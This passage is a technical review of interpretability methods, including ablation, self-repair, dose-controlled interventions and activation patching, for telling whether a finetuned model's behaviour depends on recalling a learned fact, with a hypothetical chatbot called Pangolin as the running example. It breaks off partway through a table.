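To find which components retrieve the fact at the last position, Nief and colleagues needed to separate retrieving the fact from the general ability to answer this kind of question. They used the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained only on sentences where Werner Herzog comes before Nicolas Cage usually can't complete the relation in the opposite order. They trained one model on both orders and another on only one, then grafted components of the first into the second at the last position. Both models had learned to answer this kind of question, but only the first could complete the relation in the order missing from the second's training data.

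In Gemma and Llama, the feedforward blocks and attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the ability. The output matrix writes the result of attention into the residual stream, and leaving it out lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. The rest of the attention block made little difference, presumably because both models had already learned which tokens to attend to.

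A second experiment combined three models: the base model, one trained on other film facts, and one trained on the tested facts. At the last position, the attention weights came from the model trained on other facts, while the output matrices and feedforward blocks came from the model trained on the tested facts. At the first actor's name, the attention weights came from the model trained on other facts and everything else from the base model. This hybrid reached 63% accuracy in Gemma and 34% in Llama. Since no component at the name had been trained on the tested facts, the facts must have come from the last position.

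Retrieval this late complicates the Pangolin test. If a researcher deletes the fact only in the middle layers, where Meinke and Evans guessed that a model recalls it, the last quarter of the layers can retrieve it again from the name. The deletion therefore has to continue through the final layer. However, a fact retrieved so late may let the model supply a name but not change the language of a whole reply, which might need several more layers of processing. The film experiments can't settle this because they measure only whether a model can complete the fact, not wider behaviour such as whether it recommends the film to a fan of the co-star.

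The measure of accuracy is also lenient, because the right token doesn't have to come first. Nief and colleagues print five randomly chosen examples from Gemma with finetuned weights only at the last position. The correct name is among the top five tokens in four of them, but comes first in only one. In another, the model gives a wrong name a probability of 92% and the right one 3.5%. A single pathway often makes the right answer more probable without making the model likely to give it, and single pathways looked weaker when the researchers required the right token to come first. They also became weaker when the researchers trained the models more gently, using a tenth of the learning rate and mixing in ordinary text and film reviews. Pangolin models trained on documents diluted with web pages may have less redundancy than these film models, although nobody has measured this.

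Grafting also transfers whatever else the chosen components learned in finetuning, which for Pangolin could include a direct tendency to write German. Grafting shows that a route can supply the fact when the other is missing, but not that the route is active when both are present.

### Redundancy and self-repair

In the invented example, the model retrieves the fact in both places before anyone intervenes, so deleting one copy needn't affect the other. In self-repair, by contrast, later components change their output in response to the ablation. To distinguish redundancy from self-repair, the researcher compares what each later component contributes in the intact and ablated runs. A component that contributes the same amount in both was redundant, while a change that offsets the loss is self-repair.

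McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer's attention at a time by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. They measured each layer's direct effect, the amount by which its output raises the logit of the model's chosen answer without passing through any later layer. They compared this with the ablation's total effect on the same logit.

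For most layers and prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation may also disrupt later layers. When the researchers removed attention at layer 18 in one example, the attention block at layer 20 contributed more than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late feedforward blocks that had been lowering the favoured answer's logit also lowered it less after the ablation.

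Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest. At layer 23 of 32, the amount of later compensation was predictable from the removed layer's direct effect, with a linear fit explaining 92% of its variance. At every layer past layer 13, compensation was incomplete on average, so ablations still had some effect.

The Chinchilla model repairs itself after ablation even though it was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off components during training. Dropout had been an earlier explanation for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would reward robustness.

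In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same phenomenon in ordinary text by removing single attention heads from Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

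Self-repair appeared in many late heads, but it was too irregular to correct by multiplying every ablation result by a standard factor. When the same head was removed, later components might restore almost none of its lost effect on one token and more than all of it on another, so that removing the head helped. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of that effect had no clear relation to the result of removing the head.

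Part of the repair was purely arithmetical. Before a transformer turns the residual stream into logits, it divides the vector by a scale *S* that is proportional to its length. A head that agrees with the rest of the model makes this vector longer. Removing the head shortens it to a new scale *S*′, so everything else counts for more:

$$
\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}
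$$

Here ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5, and removing it shortens the vector so that *S*/*S*′ = 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.30 to the original logit and increases the loss from removing the head to 0.51, for a net change of −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss without any other component compensating for the head. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

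Another part came from a few feedforward neurons that had been counteracting the head. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit, which causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. For one head in Llama-7B, the most important such neuron offset at least 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons involved varied between prompts. In a smaller model, no single neuron was among the top ten for more than 16% of tokens.

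They also considered the possibility that each layer improves a provisional answer held in the residual stream. If one head doesn't do its part, a later head that can do the same thing may do it instead. Some of their experiments fit this explanation, but they also found heads whose loss nothing seemed to compensate for. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Ablation as a dose

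Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, that apparent repair is usually opposition already present in the intact model. They say researchers have found this hard to recognise because standard ablations disturb different prompts by different amounts.

They measure this disturbance on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. Let *a* be a component's activation on the prompt under test, *a*′ its activation on the partner prompt, and *m* the midpoint between them. Replacing *a* with a value *v* gives a dose of

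$$
\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}
$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation as it was, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and a dose of −1 replaces the activation with the partner's. A lower dose is therefore a stronger intervention, despite the name.

This puts the earlier replacements for the language direction on a single scale. The component averaged 6 for German and 2 for French, so in the German prompt, setting it to the midpoint of 4 gives a dose of 0, setting it to 2 gives −1, and setting it to zero gives −2. In the French prompt, setting it to zero gives a dose of +2, which makes the chatbot look twice as French as before.

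Replacing an activation with its average over many prompts is closer to neutral overall, but not necessarily for a particular pair of prompts. Suppose two prompts have components of 5.2 and 4.8, so each is 0.2 from their midpoint of 5. Setting the first to the general average of 4 is then a dose of −5, because 4 is 1 below the midpoint, or five times that distance. If the replacement value comes from another prompt instead, the dose depends on which prompt is used.

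Ahmad and colleagues applied controlled doses to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged matched true and false statements. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, carried a little over half of the logit margin between "true" and "false". The researchers varied the dose to the core and measured how much each later component supported the correct verdict. For component *r*, the relation was close to a straight line:

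$$
E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda
$$

Here own<sub>*r*</sub> is the component's contribution at a dose of 0, and the slope *γ*<sub>*r*</sub> is how strongly it follows the core. A component with a negative *γ*<sub>*r*</sub> is a counterweight, which gives more support to the correct verdict as the core gives less. One with a positive *γ*<sub>*r*</sub> is a relay, which passes the core's signal on. Of the 81 components the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights.

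One counterweight neuron in Gemma contributed −2.1 logits to the correct verdict in the intact model and +1.1 at a dose of −1, which reverses the core's signal. A straight line between those points puts its contribution at about −0.5 at a dose of 0, so removing the signal takes away most of the neuron's opposition to the verdict. The neuron supports the verdict only when the signal is reversed, because it then counteracts the reversed signal. A true backup would instead stay at its resting value until the core's signal was weak enough, and then switch on.

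The lines also predicted results at doses not used to fit them. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, and the predictions for ½ and −½ explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. They could also predict which later components would have steep slopes without running the model, by measuring how closely the core's output aligned with what each component reads. In GPT-2 small, on a task that involves identifying who receives something, seven of the ten attention heads that could respond followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

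This is good evidence that the apparent repair on the true-or-false task comes mostly from standing opposition. It is weaker evidence against other mechanisms elsewhere. The study covers one kind of judgement at one token, and the researchers chose components whose output words concern truth or falsity, so they could have missed a backup that writes something else. Their lines describe averages over hundreds of statement pairs, while much of the irregularity Rushing and Nanda reported was between individual tokens. Uncontrolled doses may explain that irregularity, but nobody has shown this for facts in ordinary text.

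The two studies also differ on how much rescaling contributes (it accounts for at most 4.5% of the effect in the later one), but they used different interventions. Removing a head often reduces the residual stream's norm, while swapping a neuron's value for one from a matched prompt may not. The rescaling that Rushing and Nanda found could therefore still affect a crude deletion of the Pangolin fact.

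### Which kinds of compensation undermine the argument

Compensation matters for Pangolin only in some cases. If a later layer retrieves "answers in German" after a deletion, the model still has the fact, so continued German answers don't count against recall. Rescaling and reduced opposition from other components amplify or unmask whatever else was pushing the model towards German, but they don't supply the fact. If the fact is gone from every place, that push must have come from something else, and the continued German answers are still evidence for learning during finetuning.

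Compensation of this kind distorts estimates of how much the behaviour depends on recall. Suppose the fact adds 2.0 nats to the log-odds of German, and a counterweight that responds to the fact subtracts 1.4. Deleting the fact then lowers the log-odds by only 0.6. This is the fact's correct total effect in this model, because the counterweight is always active when the fact is present, but it is much smaller than the fact's direct contribution. Researchers should say which of the two they are estimating.

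### Deleting several routes together

The obvious response to redundancy is to delete the fact in several places at once, which is called joint ablation. For two candidate places, the researcher needs all four conditions in the table at the start of this section. Deleting the fact in both places shows their combined effect, and deleting it in only one shows how much that place matters while the other is intact.

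When there are many candidates, researchers need a quicker way to find the second route. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests one on GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had identified three main heads for a task and eight backups. Ranking the other 141 heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model scored 0.60 at picking out the backups, where 0.50 is chance and 1.00 would put every backup above every other head. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the main heads were removed scored 0.94.

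In the invented Pangolin example, deleting the fact at the last position causes a drop of 0.05 in the intact model, but 0.71 once the fact at the name has also been deleted. For 100 candidates, testing every pair would take 4,950 joint deletions, while removing one known route and checking which deletions then have a larger effect takes about 200 single tests. This shortcut fails if there are three routes and each is enough on its own. After the first is removed, the second and third can still compensate for each other, so the effect of deleting either one doesn't grow much. The researcher would have to delete two routes before the importance of the third became clear.

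Deleting components together can also increase compensation. When Ahmad and colleagues gave both core neurons in Gemma a dose of −3, ten of the 12 components that had opposed the correct verdict began to support it, compared with three when they gave either neuron that dose alone. Part of this compensation comes from pushing the neurons so far past neutral. For Pangolin, replacing the language component in both places with the midpoint or a French-speaking chatbot's value would avoid the extra push that comes from setting it to zero.

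The recall pathway retrieves the fact at the last position, but the model also selects its first word there. Removing everything that finetuning added at this position would stop the German under either explanation, so the earlier controls for damage are especially important when a joint deletion includes this position.

If German replies fall from 80% to 4% only when both copies of the fact are deleted, and the controls behave as expected, the earlier single-site results were false negatives and the behaviour depends on recall. If German stays near 75% after a complete joint deletion, the model doesn't need either of those two routes. It might still use a third, perhaps at the words between the name and the end of the prompt. Deleting the fact at every position and layer would rule out a third route, but only if the researcher's direction represents the fact equally well everywhere. That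 is unlikely when one pathway builds up the fact at the name and another retrieves it in the final layers.

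## Patching the fact's representation in, or moving it between layers

In activation patching, the researcher copies a whole activation from one run into another. This doesn't require knowing how the model encodes the fact in that activation, or finding a direction that represents the fact equally well everywhere. Patching can also add the fact to a run that lacks it, which deletion can't do.

### Where the patch comes from

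*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* explains the procedure with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris":

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence, the source.
2. Save one activation, such as the residual stream at one layer and position.
3. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", the target, and overwrite the same activation with the saved one.

If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the saved activation carried something that determines the answer.

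Suppose that finetuning documents taught the model that a chatbot named Pangolin answers in German and that another, Heron, answers in French. A researcher asks both chatbots the same English question and copies the state at Pangolin's name into the run for Heron. If Heron then replies in German, the state was enough to change the language, but it may have carried only Pangolin's identity, leaving later layers to look up the language. To check, the researcher can apply the same patch and ask who makes Heron. If the model still names Heron's own maker, the patch moved the language without the rest of Pangolin's identity. Patching the whole state will usually move both, so the researcher may have to patch a single direction. If Heron still replies in French, either the state didn't carry the fact, or the model had already copied "French" to a later position before the patch.

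The patched activations can also come from another model run on the same prompt. Copying finetuned activations into the base model tests whether they are sufficient for the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary. Asking the patched base model which language Pangolin uses helps interpret the first test. If it can name German but still replies in English, the patch carried the fact, but the base model lacks something else that finetuning taught. If it replies in German but can't name the language, the patch probably carried a tendency to write German rather than the fact. If neither changes, the patch didn't carry the fact in a form that the base model can use. In the second test, if the finetuned model still replies in German, it doesn't need what finetuning had added at the patched point, although later layers may add it again. Patching between models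 also transfers everything the earlier layers accumulated, which weight grafting avoids.

Finally, the source can be another layer of the same model on the same prompt, so no outside information enters the run. Suppose a model can name Pangolin's language but replies in English. If moving the state at the name from layer 20 to layer 12 produces German, the model already had the fact, but not where it could use it to choose the language. If nothing changes, the state may not contain the fact, or the model may have no layers that would act on it. For a model that already replies in German, the researcher can instead overwrite a late state at the name with an early one, which removes whatever the layers in between retrieved there. If the German stops, the reply depended on something those layers added. If it continues, the model either didn't need those additions or got them elsewhere.

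### Facts that a model can recall but not use

Patching between layers can help explain why finetuned models often recite facts that they fail to use. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) took facts from a biomedical database (STaRK-Prime) and an academic one (STaRK-MAG). They turned each fact, which linked two entities, into a question such as "Which drug targets the gene or protein IGFBP3?", with the answer "Mecasermin". Before finetuning, none of the six Qwen and Llama models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters, answered more than 6% of such questions correctly. The researchers then finetuned each model on 1,000 facts with LoRA.

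They tested the models on two kinds of question that were absent from the training data. A chaining question requires two facts in sequence. For example, a model that has learned that embryos express IGFBP3 and that Mecasermin targets IGFBP3 has to say which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in embryos. An intersection question asks what two entities have in common, such as a protein that carries both of two drugs. These were the results for Qwen-2.5-7B:

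| | Biomedical facts | Academic facts |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of single facts | 0.996 | 0.982 |
| Chaining, unpatched | 0.124 | 0.068 |
| Chaining, best patch | 0.504 | 0.310 |
| Intersection, unpatched | 0.774 | 0.976 |
| Intersection, best patch | 0.956 | 0.994 |

The patches come from a procedure that Dai and colleagues call self-patching:

1. Run the finetuned model on the chaining question and save the residual stream at the first entity ("embryo") after one layer.
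2. Run the same question again and overwrite the state at the same tokens after a different layer.
3. Let the run finish and check the answer.
4. Repeat for every pair of source and target layers.

Self-patching doesn't need a successful run to copy from, so it works even on questions the model always gets wrong. The best patches multiplied chaining accuracy by 2.2 to 6.2 across all six models and both databases. The most effective patches copied a state from early or late layers into the middle ones. Dai and colleagues conclude that finetuning stores facts where direct recall can use them, but that the facts often don't reach the middle layers, where the model does its multi-step reasoning.

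These patches may have worked for other reasons. Moving a late state back to the middle runs it through the same layers twice, so the model may have needed more layers. Moving an early state forward deletes everything the layers in between had added at those tokens, so it may work by removing interference. Under any of these explanations, the model still had information it needed and failed to use it.

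Dai and colleagues also repeated the scan throughout training, on models that each learned the facts for only one question. Patching rarely helped before a model could recall its facts. Among models that eventually answered the chaining question, when they first recalled their facts, at least one patch put the right answer first in 63% of Qwen-2.5-7B runs and 73% of Llama-3.1-8B runs, compared with 5% and 12% without a patch. In other runs, patches began to work but the model never learned to answer the question without one. The researchers suggest that once a model answers its training questions correctly, the loss becomes too small to drive further changes.

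### How much the best patch shows

The rise from 0.124 to 0.504 is an upper bound on what these patches could achieve in practice. The researchers counted a question as recovered if any pair of layers gave the right answer, but someone who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which patch to choose. Qwen-2.5-3B's 36 layers also allow 1,260 patches per question, so some could give the right answer by accident. If each had an independent one-in-2,000 chance of doing so, 47% of questions would count as recovered. The real chances are not independent, since neighbouring layers hold similar states, but the example shows how much a search can inflate the result.

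Dai and colleagues patched in the state from an unrelated question to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Chaining accuracy in Qwen-2.5-7B rose to only 0.194, so the content of the patch seems to matter. However, the comparison favours the real patches, because they were tried across every pair of layers, while the control copied each unrelated state only into the layer it came from. In the 36-layer model, the control had 36 attempts per question and the real patches had 1,260.

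Comparing positions gives more convincing evidence. In Qwen-2.5-7B models that had memorised their facts but couldn't chain them, patching at the first entity recovered the correct answer to 64% of the questions, against 40% at the end of the prompt and 14% at a random position. If every position had the same search over layers, the search alone can't explain the difference. The researchers also patched in the state from the training question instead of the chaining question. In Qwen-2.5-3B, the success rates of the layer pairs were similar for the two sources (correlation 0.80), so the useful state is already present when the model simply recalls the fact.

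Asking Qwen-2.5-7B to write out its two reasoning steps raised chaining accuracy to 0.390. This increase was about 70% of the gain from the best patches, and it required no search. The same request reduced accuracy on intersection questions from 0.774 to 0.398, perhaps partly because the researchers marked answers without the required label as wrong.

To test what a fixed choice of layers could achieve, Dai and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulled the first entity's state halfway up the model towards its state three-quarters of the way up. They then tested the models without patches. Chaining accuracy rose from 0.096 to 0.187 in Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.132 to 0.157 in Llama-3.2-3B, while recall stayed high. In Qwen-2.5-3B, applying the same loss to the tokens just before the entity made no difference, so the benefit is real, but it is far smaller than the best patches suggest,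 which reached 0.542 in that model. In pilot runs, pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 worked about as well as pulling layer 11 towards layer 18, so the improvement may not depend on moving facts stored in later layers to earlier ones.

The unpatched model recalled 99.6% of its biomedical facts but answered only 12.4% of the questions that required two of them. This gap does not depend on the patching results, which may be inflated. A model can evidently represent and recall a fact without the fact driving the behaviour that depends on it. If the Pangolin model can name German but replies in English, it has not necessarily forgotten anything. However, the chaining questions only test whether a model can give another factual answer, and the gap may be larger or smaller for a habit such as replying in German.

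### A state that controls retrieval

A patch can also restore an answer without carrying the fact. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* describes finetuning Pythia-410M on invented capitals, written only as "The capital of X is Y". The model completed sentences in that form almost perfectly, but never produced the capital after "- Capital of X:". Copying the state at the last position before the answer (the "context state") from the first kind of prompt into the second raised accuracy from 0 to 0.963. The opposite patch reduced accuracy on the first kind from 0.997 to 0.023.

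The patched state carried a signal to retrieve the answer rather than the answer itself. A context state from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well (0.951), as did one from a question about a country's population (0.928), and the model still gave the right capital for the country named in the prompt it was answering. Patching in a random vector of the same length restored nothing, and neither did patching the state at the country's name.

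A patch at the last position could turn Pangolin's German on or off in the same way. Patching a state from a Heron prompt into a Pangolin prompt that had failed to produce German would help to show what the state carries. If the model then produces German, the state carries a signal to retrieve whatever the model knows about the chatbot. If it produces French, the state carries Heron's language.

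The researchers then tested whether the context state also matters while the model is learning. They trained the model on new capitals, again written only as statements, but added a vector to its context state at layer 4 just before each capital. To calculate the vector, they took the average state for a different kind of request, subtracted the average for statements, and used capitals outside the test. For each sentence, they chose at random between the vectors for three kinds of request and no vector at all. They removed the intervention after training and tested the model on "The capital of X:", a form that they had not used in training or to calculate the vectors:

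| Shift during training | Capitals, Pythia-410M | Capitals, Pythia-1.4B | Capitals, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Birth years, Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.024 | 0.266 | 0.482 | 0.246 |
| Random | 0.100 | 0.332 | 0.722 | 0.445 |
| Targeted | 0.943 | 0.904 | 0.993 | 0.983 |

The random shifts were the same size as the targeted ones. For capitals, they barely helped either Pythia model, so the direction of the shift mattered. They produced over a quarter of the improvement for birth years and almost half in Qwen, perhaps because varying the state during training itself helps. Accuracy on the original statements was at least 0.99 in every condition, so the intervention didn't work by teaching the facts better.

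The test is narrower than "untrained form" suggests, though, because "The capital of X:" ends in a colon, as do all three kinds of request used to calculate the vectors. The models may mainly have learned to retrieve facts after a colon. In a separate experiment, adding a single direction that separates prompts ending in "is" from prompts ending in a colon raised accuracy on the list form from 0 to 0.921.

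Still, two models can train on identical sentences and complete them equally well, yet differ greatly in when they can retrieve the facts. If the Pangolin documents never put the model into a state like the one it enters when replying to a user, it may learn the fact but be unable to retrieve it in its replies.

### Scoring one patch on behaviour and self-description

A researcher could test whether stating the fact and acting on it depend on the same internal state by measuring how a single patch affects both. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used this kind of design in *Introspective Coupling* to study models that explain their own behaviour. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer, such as "Hint: A", and trained it to predict whether its answer would change without the hint and, if so, what the new answer would be. They based the training explanations on the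 original model's behaviour, and also trained the model to keep answering much as it had before. Its answers still drifted somewhat, but its explanations matched its new behaviour better than the original behaviour it had been trained to explain.

For the patching experiment, the researchers paired questions that had the same hint but different outcomes: the hint had changed the model's answer to one question but not to the other. The prompt asking for an explanation contained the whole original question, so the researchers could patch the same layer and token while the model answered the question and while it explained its answer. They measured how far each patch moved an output from its value for the target prompt towards its value for the source prompt:

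$$
\mathrm{NLD}=\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{target}}}{\ell_{\text{source}}-\ell_{\text{target}}}
$$

Here *ℓ* is the relevant logit, and NLD stands for normalised logit difference. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully reproduced the source's output. The effects on the answer and on the explanation correlated at 0.89 across layers and tokens. The correlation was 0.53 in a model trained on explanations without the constraint on its answers, and 0.20 in the original model. The original model matched only 14% to 18% of the correct explanations even with examples in the prompt, so its low correlation is less informative than the 0.53.

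A second analysis, in which Guo and colleagues compared the explanation with the answer the model gave without the hint, had a less consistent result. Patches still produced correlated effects when they went from a question where the hint had mattered to one where it hadn't, but not in the other direction. The researchers don't know why. This analysis was also noisier because they had to patch tokens that the two prompts didn't share.

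A researcher could adapt the design to Pangolin by writing one introduction to the chatbot and following it with either an ordinary English question or "What language does this assistant answer in?" They would patch states from Pangolin's introduction into Heron's and measure how much the patch shifted the output from French toward German for each question. For the direct question, they could compare the words "German" and "French". For the ordinary question, they would need to compare common first words in the two languages, such as "Die" and "La".

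Suppose the German-minus-French score for the reply is −3 for Heron and +5 for Pangolin, and a patch raises Heron's score to +1. The NLD is (1 + 3)/(5 + 3) = 0.5. If the same patch raises Heron's score on the direct question from −4 to +2, and Pangolin's score is +8, the NLD there is also 0.5. If patches shift the stated language and the reply by similar amounts, this favours recall at inference. If they shift the stated language but not the reply, this would suggest that the reply doesn't depend on the patched information, unless the fact reaches the reply by another route.

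A high correlation over the whole model would be less informative, because patches that change which chatbot the model recognises should change both outputs under either explanation. The most useful patches change the language but not the maker.

The 0.89 is also weak evidence about what to expect from Pangolin, because Guo and colleagues trained none of their models on declarative documents. They trained them on explanations of the models' own behaviour, which may itself have led the models to use the same states for answering and explaining.

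### When a patch creates its own pathway

Patching a single direction makes it easier to change Pangolin's language without changing its name, but it introduces another risk. For a direction *v* of length 1, the patched activation is

$$
h' = h_{\text{target}}+\big((h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{target}})\cdot v\big)\,v
$$

Patching along a direction can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to carry the information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls this an interpretability illusion and demonstrates it with a tiny network. The network turns an input *x* into three numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which is just *x*. The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the input to the output.

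Now suppose the researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third number. The source state is (5, 0, 5) and the target state is (1, 0, 1). Patching their difference along this direction adds (2, 2, 0) to the target, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched the third number. Because the first number differs between the inputs, the patch activates the second number, which had been dormant.

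Deletion can mislead in the same way. Projecting this direction out of (5, 0, 5) leaves (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls to −5 + 5 = 0. A researcher who saw the behaviour disappear could therefore conclude that it depended on this direction, even though the direction seems irrelevant to the network's normal operation.

The same effect can arise in real models. A feedforward block in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 internal numbers and reduces them to the 768 that it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of its internal activation therefore have no effect on its output, but they may still vary with the prompt. The researchers looked for a direction that determined which of two people in a sentence the model named as the recipient of something. They searched at layer 8, where earlier work had found no significant contribution from the feedforward block. Patching the whole block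 strengthened the model's preference for the right name by 8%, but patching one direction inside it, found by optimising for an effect on the output, weakened the preference by 47%. When they removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect the block's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching a direction in the residual stream reversed the preference on average, and still did so after the equivalent correction.

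The researchers also show that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to making a small edit to the weights. An edit can therefore install a fact by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. This could explain why Hase and colleagues had found that such edits succeed whether or not the edited layer contains the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the optimisation method that Makelov et al. used. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next component ignores, so even a good explanation of a network can involve such directions. In the tiny network, patching the third number is supposed to be the legitimate intervention. When Wu and colleagues removed the part of that direction that couldn't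 affect the output, patching what remained moved the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the original effect. Even the legitimate direction therefore counts as an illusion under the test.

This result depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 gives the direction (0, 2, 1)/√5. Patching along that direction gives (1, 1.6, 1.8), so the output is 5 and the full effect returns, although they suggest in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse. The misleading direction gives the same result, because the output depends on only one direction and the correction turns both candidates into it. The test therefore can't distinguish the two candidates in this network, though it can in a block with 768 outputs.

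Wu and colleagues also dispute the GPT-2 evidence. The direction inside the feedforward block changed the model's chosen name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* had already argued against relying on how often the answer changes, because several components can share a signal. A component that shifts the model's preference by half may matter even if it seldom changes the answer alone.

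The deeper disagreement is about what counts as part of the network's computation. In the tiny network, the direction (1, 1, 0) contributes +*x* to the output and (1, −1, 0) contributes −*x*. These contributions cancel unless one of them is patched. Wu and colleagues treat this as a real property of the network, which copies its input in more than one way. The original paper accepts that the choice between these descriptions is arbitrary in the tiny network, but considers it implausible that nearly every feedforward block between two communicating components contains such a cancelling pair for the information they exchange.

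In the Pangolin test, a patch along one direction shows that changing the activation this way can change the language of the reply, but not that the model normally chooses the language through that direction. Patching the whole component as well can reveal a warning sign. If replacing a feedforward block's entire activation leaves Heron replying in French, but replacing one direction inside it produces German, the single direction may have activated a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. A direction calculated from average differences in the residual stream is a safer starting point than one optimised inside a feedforward block to produce German, because the optimisation selects for an effect on the reply whether or not the direction carries the fact.

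## Implications worked out when asked, or stored during finetuning

Finetuning on one fact can also change a model's answers about things that follow from it. A model finetuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" may answer "Japanese" when asked what language people speak in John Doe's city, although no finetuning sentence mentioned a language. The model could be retrieving Tokyo and combining it with what it learned about the city before finetuning. Or finetuning could have stored a direct link from John Doe to Japanese, which would let the model answer without retrieving Tokyo.

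Stored conclusions are the hardest case for ablation. If a model trained on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" still answers "Japanese" after a researcher deletes Tokyo from its activations, it evidently isn't using Tokyo. But the training sentence still caused the answer, because a model trained on "John Doe lives in Paris" would have answered "French". Ablation only tests what the model uses at inference. To find out what caused the behaviour during training, the researcher has to train a second model on different text and compare the two.

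The same is true of Pangolin. If the model keeps writing German once the fact is removed, it may still have acquired the habit only because the documents stated the fact. "Learning during finetuning" therefore means only that the model no longer uses the fact, not that the fact was irrelevant.

### Three roles in producing an implication

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied how a model finetuned on a fact linking John Doe to Tokyo can reach answers like "Japanese". They sort the components involved (attention heads and feedforward blocks at particular layers and token positions) into three groups. Informative components store the new link in their changed weights. Upstream components supply the input that activates this link, such as a representation of the name. Downstream components turn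 Tokyo into "Japanese". On this account, finetuning only has to change the informative components, because pretraining has already built the other two groups.

Each group has its own score. *R* is the log-probability that the base model gives to the first token of the right answer. A component *C* has weights *W*<sub>*C*</sub>, input *z*<sub>*C*</sub> and output *y*<sub>*C*</sub> = *f*<sub>*C*</sub>(*z*<sub>*C*</sub>, *W*<sub>*C*</sub>). A prime marks a value from the finetuned model, a bar marks an average over the dataset, and an arrow means "replaced with":

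$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{informative} &= R[W_C\leftarrow W_C']-R\\
\text{downstream} &= R[y_C\leftarrow f_C(z_C',W_C)]-R\\
\text{upstream} &= \Delta_C(W_{\text{late}}')-\Delta_C(W_{\text{late}}),\qquad \Delta_C=R-R[y_C\leftarrow \bar y_C]
\end{aligned}
$$

The informative score is the improvement from giving the base model one component's finetuned weights. The downstream score is the improvement when the component keeps its original weights but receives the input it would have had in the finetuned model. If a late block with its original weights makes "Japanese" more likely when its input contains Tokyo, it could already link the two before finetuning.

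The upstream score is how much more damage ablating a component does when the later layers have their finetuned weights than when they have their old ones. For example, averaging out the state that identifies John Doe might do only 0.1 nats of damage in the base model, which has no information about him. If it does 0.9 nats of damage with the finetuned later layers, which encode where he lives, the score is 0.8.

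The informative and downstream scores measure the effect of adding something to the base model, so they test sufficiency, not necessity. Feng and colleagues also estimated the scores from gradients, which is accurate only for small changes. They therefore checked the results by controlling which layers could learn.

### Early and late storage

For the main experiments, Feng and colleagues used OLMo-7B, a 32-layer model, and randomly paired 20 invented names with 20 cities. In one dataset, the training facts had the form "John Doe lives in Tokyo", and the test prompt was "The people in the city John Doe is from speak". The new fact is the first step, and the second is the city's language, which the model had learned before finetuning. The other dataset reversed the order. The model was trained on "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and had to complete "The mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji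 Temple is", so it had to identify the city from what it had learned earlier before using the new fact.

They measured the right answer's rank, which is the number of the other 19 possible answers that the model gave a higher probability. A rank of 0 is perfect, and random guessing averages 9.5.

The scores pointed to different storage sites for the two kinds of implication. For the language questions, the useful weight changes were in early and middle feedforward blocks at the tokens of the person's name. For the mayor questions, they were mostly in late blocks at the last position. To test this, the researchers froze some layers at their original weights during finetuning. In a separate experiment, they finetuned every layer and then reset some of them:

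| Layers with original weights | City fact | Language implied | Mayor fact | Mayor implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
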